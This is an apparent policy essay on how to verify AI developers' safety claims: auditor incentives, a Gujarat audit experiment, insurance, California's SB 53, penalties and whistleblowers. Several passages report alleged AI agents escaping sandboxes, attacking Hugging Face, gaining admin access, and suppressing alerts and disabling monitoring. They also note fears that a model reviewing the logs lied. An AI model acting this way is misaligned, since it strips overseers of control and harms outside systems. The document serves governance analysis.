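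Auditors compete for developers' business, which rewards them for giving developers what they want. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. Developers have more reason to shop around when a good report is worth more to them. AI Frontiers notes that a version of SB 813 would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met a private organisation's standards. Under California's final law, an audit counts only as relevant evidence in such a lawsuit, so developers have less reason to seek a lenient auditor.

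Fathom wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks, but it accepts that a competitive market works better when verification is voluntary. A developer that volunteers presumably wants a certificate that customers will believe, while one that is compelled may only want to pass. Developers also disagree with each other. According to Fathom, Anthropic proposed pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, while OpenAI proposed that developers hire their own auditors.

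### Signs of pressure on AI evaluators

In October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that they can keep working with them, CalMatters reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assembly member who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators have told her they "have to be careful" because they want developers to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

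These statements show that some evaluators feel the pressure, but not that any has changed a finding because of it. Saurous's testimony is the stronger evidence, because he described his own line of work on the record and had little to gain from doing so. He also described pressure over access more than fees, so an auditor who charged nothing could still feel it.

METR depended on OpenAI for both access and tools when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. The investigators used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to run its models, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), citing TIME. They had too many agent records to read by hand, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack. They couldn't rule out that the model "lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, called the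 work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

Paying for the credits would have made METR a large customer of the company it was investigating, which isn't obviously better. Using a rival's model would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor. The investigators could have avoided both problems by running an open-weight model on their own computers, though that model might have missed more. A public fund could at least pay for the computing, so that investigators wouldn't need free credits from the company they are investigating.

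More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking for stronger norms. They want evaluators to fully control what they publish and to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. They also suggest that developers give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. A developer would then find it harder to punish a critical group by shutting it out, because the others could still report the same problem.

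### An experiment with pollution auditors

Nobody has measured how often AI auditors slant their reports. The best evidence on auditors' pay and selection comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system for choosing and paying real auditors there, alongside the experiment on random inspections.

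Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured pollution in three seasons a year and reported to the state's pollution board. As safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

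The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned about half to a new system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
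- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers calculated a gap for each pollutant:

gap = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

The researchers divided each gap between an auditor's reading and the repeat reading by the standard deviation, which measures how much readings vary. This let them combine pollutants measured in different units. They then averaged the gaps for water pollutants and for air pollutants separately, and took the average of the two as the score. An auditor whose readings all matched the repeats would score zero.

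Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand. These showed that auditors had been underreporting airborne particles from boilers. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat readings. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit.

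| Share of particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Pollution changes from day to day, so two readings taken honestly will often differ. But chance would make the auditors' figures too high about as often as too low, and it wouldn't cluster them just under the limit.

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the terms of the work, not from recruiting auditors who were more honest.

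The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, and nearly all of the difference came from cleaner waste water. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the fall as 28%. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. These plants also had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the board seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its power unless its pollution was far above the limit.

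Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped, but other things could have changed at the same time. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

### What could work for AI

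A state could easily copy the common fund. If 12 developers each needed an annual audit costing $1 million, a levy would have to raise $12 million a year, and no auditor's income would depend on pleasing a particular developer. The state would have to set the fee high enough to cover careful work, including reading the logs, so that auditors don't have to guess.

Random assignment is feasible for AI auditors too, but the state would have fewer to choose from. It would have to exclude auditors with conflicts of interest, and if only five firms had the necessary skill, two or three might remain for some developers. An AI auditor also needs time to learn how a company's systems work. For settings like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than one year. A three-year assignment would work as long as the developer couldn't end it early. The state would also have to guarantee access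 to records, because an assigned auditor who needs the company's permission to see them is still under pressure to stay on good terms with it.

The other two parts of the Gujarat system depend on measurements that are easy to repeat. An engineer could visit the same boiler with the same kind of instrument and compare the new reading with the auditor's. Parts of an AI audit are just as easy to repeat, and stored records, unlike smoke, stay the same between visits. Suppose the auditor of claim C read 60 agent sessions and wrongly passed 5 of them. A second team that reread 12 of the 60, chosen at random, would have about a 69% chance of finding at least one of these errors. At 45 minutes per session, this would take nine hours. Rescoring the transcripts behind claim A would be similarly simple.

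Claim D, that there was no reportable incident, is harder to recheck. The legal definition of a reportable incident is open to dispute, so if a second auditor disagreed, that wouldn't show that the first was careless. An overall judgement that a model's risk is low can't be checked by repeating a measurement. If the state paid auditors for agreeing with a second team on such questions, it would encourage them to guess the other team's answer.

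Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative from Rahman (2012), in which whoever hires the inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could have one trusted employee at the invented company run ten harmless agent sessions with the monitor disconnected, then count how many the auditor found. This would test diligence more directly than a second opinion. It wouldn't reveal much about independence if the auditor suspected the sessions were planted, because reporting them wouldn't hurt the client.

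The clustering that exposed Gujarat's auditors would be hard to spot in AI audits. The researchers could see it because they had hundreds of readings to compare. A dozen AI audit reports a year, each with its own definitions, would not show such a pattern, so a regulator would have to recheck individual files.

The study also offers some support for letting developers choose their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that reputation gives auditors better incentives in a market with only a few of them, as in AI auditing, and that even in Gujarat some auditors charged more because they had a reputation for accuracy. But they add that recent American history shows that a concentrated market still needs oversight to keep reports honest.

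Gujarat adopted a weaker system than the one Duflo and colleagues had tested, which suggests that rechecking auditors' readings is the part of the reform most likely to be lost. The board approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the High Court's agreement, which came in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither plants nor officials can pick them, and the fee is fixed. The International Growth Centre's summary also lists random checks of auditors' work, but 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that officials were still reviewing the reports themselves and that nobody had begun repeating the readings on site. Possible reasons include a lack of money and staff, and resistance from existing auditors. Duflo and colleagues had argued that a plant could still pay its auditor on the side if nobody rechecked the readings.

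### Public testers

A government laboratory has no clients to lose, which is the best reason to have public employees do the audits. It can also keep its expertise from one audit to the next and see classified information that a private firm can't. But AISI and CAISI depend largely on agreements with developers for access to closed models, so they may face some of the pressure that Saurous described.

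The European Union's AI Act gives outside experts a more secure position through a scientific panel, which began work in June 2026 with 60 members. If the panel finds that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can issue an alert that allows the European Commission to use its investigative powers. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, TNW reports. The panel doesn't need a developer's invitation to do either, but 60 advisers can't replace full-time testers.

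Public inspectors can fail too. Gujarat's High Court brought in private auditors because people thought the state's own inspections weren't working. A government may also want its domestic AI companies to succeed, or may want to punish one that has criticised it. Public salaries make it hard to recruit people who could work for a developer instead. A state could give public testers the work that needs secrecy, such as weapons tests, and have them recheck private auditors' work, which would require fewer people than doing every audit.

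### Insurers with money at risk

An essay in AI Frontiers, republished by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), proposes replacing developer-hired verifiers with compulsory liability insurance for harm that a developer's models cause. An insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to examine the risk closely before setting a price.

Suppose an insurer covers the invented company for up to $1 billion and puts the chance of a full claim at 1% a year, for an expected payout of $10 million a year. If the unconnected cluster makes the chance 2%, the expected payout is $20 million, so a $1 million audit would be well worth it. If the audit revealed the higher risk, the insurer could raise the premium or refuse cover until the company connected the cluster. Unlike an auditor hired by the developer, the insurer would lose money by believing a false reassurance.

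This works best for losses that happen often enough for insurers to learn from them. If the annual risk of a loss were 2%, an insurer that charged for only 1% would still have about an 82% chance of going ten years without a claim. It could undercut more careful rivals for that decade, and developers would have good reason to choose it, so they would shop for careless insurers instead of lenient auditors.

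Insurance works even less well for catastrophes. If an accident caused $50 billion of damage, the insurer in the example would pay $1 billion and have no financial reason to prevent the other $49 billion. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a memo that defends compulsory cover, lists this kind of gap among those remaining, along with unexpected changes in the law and many losses at once. For example, a flaw in one popular model could lead to claims from thousands of businesses on the same day. An insurer also has no commercial reason to tell the regulator what it found, so a law would have to require that.

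Existing insurance products cover much smaller harms. HSB, part of the reinsurance company Munich Re, sells AI liability insurance to small and medium businesses. One of its examples is water damage caused by a chatbot's faulty installation guide, according to *The coverage gap*. The AI Underwriting Company combines standards, audits and insurance for AI agents, as its founders explain in The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*. Such policies may produce useful data on everyday failures, but they fall far short of insuring a frontier developer against a disaster.

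### California's rules and recommendations

In California, companies choose and pay their own auditors, but AB 1405 restricts who can do the work. From 2029, an auditor can't carry out a covered audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, according to Mondaq's summary. It also can't evaluate its own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. The state's Government Operations Agency can investigate alleged violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors that also become IVOs must report each year any funding sources that bear on their independence.

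These rules would stop an engineer who ran the invented company's monitor from leaving in March and auditing it in June. It is less clear whether they cover ordinary fees, a financial interest every paid auditor has, or free computing credits. The summary also includes no rule against an auditor taking a job with the developer after the audit, and no routine rechecking of auditors' work. Auditors in Gujarat filed false readings despite certification, rotation and the threat of removal, because hardly anyone checked their work.

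The November 2026 report that called for wider incident reporting also proposes stronger rules for auditors. Hadfield was one of its four outside advisers. The report recommends that California license independent verification organisations and be able to revoke the licence of any that lacks independence or technical expertise. It also says the state should consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting AI companies hire them. The two ideas could be combined, with licensed firms competing for the state's assignments rather than for the developers' business.

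*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) adds that the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The announcement doesn't specify whether auditors would have to give the state their findings unredacted. If developers could redact the findings first, as in Illinois, an independent auditor might find the unconnected cluster without the state learning about it.

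Revoking licences would be a poor way to discipline a small profession. If California had five qualified firms, revoking one firm's licence would cut the state's auditing capacity by a fifth, so officials might overlook all but the worst failures. If the state assigned auditors, officials could instead give a careless one fewer audits or lower pay. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology raises another problem with compulsory audits, warning that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law.

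All of these are proposals, and legislators can't introduce bills to enact them before December 7, 2026. California could first test state assignment on a small scale by having auditors hired by developers and auditors assigned by the state check separate random samples of the same developers' statements. A third team would then recheck both samples. If the difference were as large as in Gujarat, where false readings fell from 29% to about 5%, roughly 40 statements in each sample would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Statements from the same company tend to share the same faults, so the samples would need to be larger, but still small enough to check within a year.

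## Are penalties enough to keep reports truthful?

An auditor who finds that claim C is false gives the invented company no reason to be more truthful next quarter unless the finding costs it something. Lawmakers use penalties to supply that cost. The economist Gary Becker worked out the logic in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats offenders as people who compare the gain from an offence with the punishment they expect. On this view, a penalty deters a false statement if

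p × F > G

A penalty deters a false report only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance that the company ends up paying it, exceeds what the company gains from the falsehood. That chance is lower than the chance of detection, because the attorney general also has to win in court. If someone finds the falsehood 30% of the time and the state wins half of those cases, the company pays 15% of the time. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would then deter only falsehoods worth less than $150,000 to the company.

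### What a developer gains from a false statement

For a developer with revenue of $40 billion a year, the maximum penalty for one violation equals about 13 minutes of revenue. But the company gains from a false statement only what it wouldn't have earned by telling the truth, and most of its revenue comes from products it would sell either way.

Suppose an honest result for claim A would delay a new model by a week, and the model would add 5% to sales. The delay would cost the company about $38 million in sales, or $19 million in profit if running the model costs half of that revenue. If the company had a 15% chance of paying the penalty, the penalty would have to exceed about $127 million to deter a false report. Better detection alone wouldn't deter one, because the company would gain 19 times the current penalty by avoiding the delay, even if the state caught every false report.

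For Claim C, by contrast, if connecting the forgotten cluster to the monitor takes $20,000 of engineers' time, a company saves money on average by connecting it when the chance of paying $1 million is above 2%. SB 53's penalty can therefore deter a company from skimping on routine work while doing little to deter a lie that lets it release a model sooner.

Being caught in a false report usually costs a developer more than the statutory penalty. A judge can issue an injunction ordering the company to change how it works, and one that delayed the new model by ten weeks would cost about $190 million in this example. If customers who provide 1% of revenue left, sales would fall by $400 million a year. Investors who bought shares relying on a false safety claim could also sue. For a company worth $500 billion, a 1% fall in value when the truth came out would be a $5 billion loss.

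These costs make a large lie much riskier, but they too depend on someone discovering it. If exposure would cost the company $500 million in all, a 15% chance of exposure means an expected loss of $75 million, well above the $19 million gain. At a 2% chance, the expected loss is $10 million, which is less than the gain. The manager who decides whether to lie may also have different incentives from the company, because SB 53 penalizes the developer, while any bonus for releasing on time goes to the manager.

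A penalty can give a company a reason to check its claims for honest mistakes, even though people who make such mistakes aren't deciding whether to lie. If claim C has a 5% chance of being wrong through carelessness, and the company would pay $1 million in 15% of such cases, the expected penalty is $7,500 a quarter, so it's worth spending up to that much on checking. That might pay for comparing the cluster's job records with the monitoring log, but it wouldn't pay for people to reread thousands of transcripts.

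### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it, according to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. For models with that rating, the framework required safeguards against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

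OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before releasing the model.

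The two sides also disagreed about the model's long-range autonomy. OpenAI based its judgement on proxy tests and the opinion of internal experts, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, but it doesn't show where the framework's threshold lay or that the new model had crossed it.

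The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny any investigation. SB 53 doesn't require the office to announce how it resolves such an allegation, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether it has dropped the matter or is still investigating.

The dispute is useful to anyone drafting a safety framework because the simplest factual question, whether the safeguards were running on release day, was never the main obstacle. An auditor could have answered it from the company's records. The obstacles were an unclear condition for applying the safeguards and an ability that nobody knew how to measure. A commitment that avoids both might read:

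"Before release, we will give each model 20 tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. If it completes ten or more and has a high cyber rating, we will not release it until the safeguards listed in Appendix B are running."

An auditor could check this promise with a run log, a rating and two dates, though twenty tasks are a crude measure of autonomy and a developer might reasonably prefer another. A regulator could also let developers rely on their interpretation of an unclear commitment only if they published that interpretation before the release. SB 53's duty to publish material changes doesn't achieve this, because a company can say it has clarified its framework rather than changed it.

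SB 53 gives developers little reason to be so precise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said it requires companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The state pleads its allegations on "information and belief". No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law, according to IBTimes UK.

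On honesty, the state mainly accuses OpenAI of misleading customers and the public about how safely it developed and tested its models. The table shows OpenAI's assurances on each subject beside the evidence. It draws on the California Attorney General's complaint and, for the evidence that agents could disable monitoring, on the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

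| What OpenAI told the public, according to the state | Evidence the state cites |
|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources |
| It used sandboxes strong enough to prevent real damage | Agents attacked Hugging Face and other outside systems, and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own. OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control |
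| It monitored its models robustly | OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. In October, it reported that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | OpenAI removed safeguards from models during testing and didn't follow its own internal policies |

This evidence varies in strength. The attack shows that the sandboxes failed, but they could have failed even if OpenAI honestly and reasonably believed they were secure. The missed signs matter more, because it would be harder for OpenAI to defend assurances it repeated after its staff had seen agents reach the internet. The October report would contradict an assurance from June only if agents could already disable the monitoring in June. Removing safeguards during a test isn't deceptive in itself, but it would support the state's case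 if OpenAI had led people to believe they stayed on.

Accounts of who discovered the attack also differ. The exact wording of each assurance will matter, but the complaint's introduction mostly paraphrases what OpenAI said. Courts often treat general praise such as "robust" as sales talk that no reasonable person would rely on, whereas "constant oversight" is closer to a factual claim that could be disproved using logs.

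"Monitoring" can also mean several things, and a customer who reads that a company monitors its agents may imagine a person watching. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded to the suit by pointing to the company's technical and independent reports on the attack and its stronger safeguards. OpenAI's objection that the state singled it out for an industry-wide problem might affect how a court judges its precautions, but it wouldn't make a false assurance true. OpenAI also denies obstructing the investigation, saying it briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging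 Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state disputes the claim about severity, citing the intrusion into an Australian government health statistics portal.

California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a considerable number of people, and argues that this danger outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. The state wants injunctions, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments.

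A penalty of $2,500 per violation can produce a small or large total, depending on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control once against each of the two companies, the total would be $400,000, or about five minutes of revenue at $40 billion a year. If it counted each of 100,000 Californians who read a misleading assurance as a violation, each company would owe $250 million. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court approved a penalty of about $302 million for misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

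The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. That remedy can't deter companies on its own, because a company that has to return its profits only when it is caught will still come out ahead on average. A court therefore has to add a penalty to the repayment.

### Why the state turned to older laws

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter in such a case, because a business practice that breaks another statute can be unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law. A prosecutor may lead with the older laws because of how the laws are worded.

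Under SB 53, the state would have to show that an assurance about sandboxes concerned either catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, or OpenAI's compliance with its published framework. The complaint's introduction accuses OpenAI of breaking its "internal policies", which may include promises that never appeared in the framework. OpenAI could also invoke SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. For a claim of fraudulent practices under the Unfair Competition Law, the state needs to show only that the public was likely to be deceived, whether or not OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a false statement.

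SB 53's enforcement section provides for a civil penalty, while the older laws let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. For a company of OpenAI's size, such an order may matter more than any penalty SB 53 allows.

Others can also use some of these older laws. A nonprofit law group sued OpenAI over the attack in a California court on September 29, seven weeks before the state did (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). In August, Alabama began investigating whether OpenAI had broken Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*). A false statement that escapes penalty under SB 53 may therefore still cost a developer a lot, though a company can't easily predict how much.

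### How an enforcer learns of a falsehood

These cases began after Hugging Face noticed that someone had broken into its systems and the publicity prompted the states to investigate. None began with a routine check of OpenAI's records. If a false claim harms nobody outside the company, as might be true of claim C, there is no outside victim to complain.

Journalists can sometimes find out what victims can't. A letter that fifteen states sent to OpenAI on August 4 (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) cited press coverage, including a Reuters story whose sources said OpenAI hadn't noticed the hacking for a week. Watchdog groups can also compare a company's public documents, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's framework and safety report. Such comparisons cost the state nothing, but they can reveal only contradictions in what a company has published.

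Once officials suspect something, they can issue a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. Alabama asked OpenAI for all potentially relevant documents and data. California served its subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued less than seven weeks later, alleging that OpenAI had given it little beyond public material and redacted messages. Even with subpoena power, the state was still looking for witnesses on the day it sued. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the attorney general's office publicly invited anyone with relevant information to come forward.

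The lawsuit gives the state more power to obtain evidence. The state can demand internal messages and question employees under oath during discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, and a judge can punish a refusal. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that this depends on the parties not settling before trial. A settlement could improve OpenAI's testing but leave the public uncertain whether the company's earlier statements were true.

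Officials also need staff who can understand the records they receive. For example, an attorney general who obtained the invented company's job records would need someone to match them to the monitoring log. In 2025, Bonta's office announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce California's new AI laws, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

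### What whistleblowers can add

An employee may know that a claim is false before anyone outside the company has reason to doubt it. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees in certain safety roles who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority to address the problem. The act also prohibits contracts that prevent such reports.

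Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. If a company dismisses a whistleblower who then sues, the whistleblower has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the whistleblower anyway for legitimate reasons.

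These protections are fairly strong, but an engineer who notices an unconnected cluster may not be in one of the roles they cover. They also exclude contractors, former employees, and anyone who goes to a journalist instead of an official. An employee who leaked to Reuters that OpenAI had missed the hacking would have had no protection under this part of the act.

SB 53 also doesn't offer whistleblowers a reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The maximum for a single penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, which wouldn't exceed that threshold, and even a 30% share would be $300,000, less than many AI researchers could lose by damaging their careers. For employees who own shares in the company, reporting a violation would also lower the value of their savings. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010)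 studied alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed more of them than the commission or auditors did, and that money helps explain why employees came forward.

A falsehood is much more likely to be reported when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows that a company's claim is false has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If three people know, the chance of at least one report is about 27%. If ten know, it is about 65%. Lying about whether the company monitored a whole cluster requires more people to keep quiet than hiding a manager's private decision to ignore one incident ticket. In practice people influence each other, so if everyone on a team expects someone else to speak up, there may be no report at all. Employees also can't report errors that nobody has noticed.

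### Verification and liability

ARI, the advocacy group, argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, which is a concern about p, the chance of paying. Supporters of penalties can answer that if there is verification but no liability, so that the penalty F is zero, a developer that fails an inspection can apologise and carry on. If a company faces penalties, its lawyers have a reason to correct a claim that an auditor finds to be wrong. Its engineers also have a reason to answer the auditor's questions carefully, because a materially false answer about catastrophic risk may itself be a violation.

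Applying the formula to the invented company shows how much random inspection can add to a penalty's deterrent effect. Suppose 8 of the company's 400 sessions went unmonitored, whistleblowers and journalists had a 5% chance of revealing this, and the state would win half of the cases it brought. The chance of paying is then 2.5%, so a $1 million penalty deters gains of up to $25,000. If an inspector also opened 40 sessions at random, the chance of detection would rise from 5% to about 59%, and the same penalty would deter gains of up to nearly $300,000.

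Under Becker's formula, the legislature could have achieved a similar effect at almost no cost to the state by raising the penalty to $12 million and hiring no inspectors. But a large, unlikely penalty still leaves most false statements uncorrected, and the regulator would keep relying on them. Developers would also have a stronger reason to write vaguely. An inspection that finds the eight sessions is useful even if nobody is fined, because the company can then connect the cluster.

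Larger penalties and better investigators don't help much if the developer can lawfully discard the evidence. SB 53's five-year record-keeping rule doesn't cover test logs or monitoring records. After the Hugging Face attack, fifteen states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the incident, according to Myrow. Such a demand protects only records that still exist when it arrives, and a company that routinely deletes its session logs after 30 days may have none left to hand over. A legislature could extend the five-year rule to the records behind every published claim and make a missing log itself a violation, so that a developer couldn't lower its risk of a penalty by keeping fewer records.
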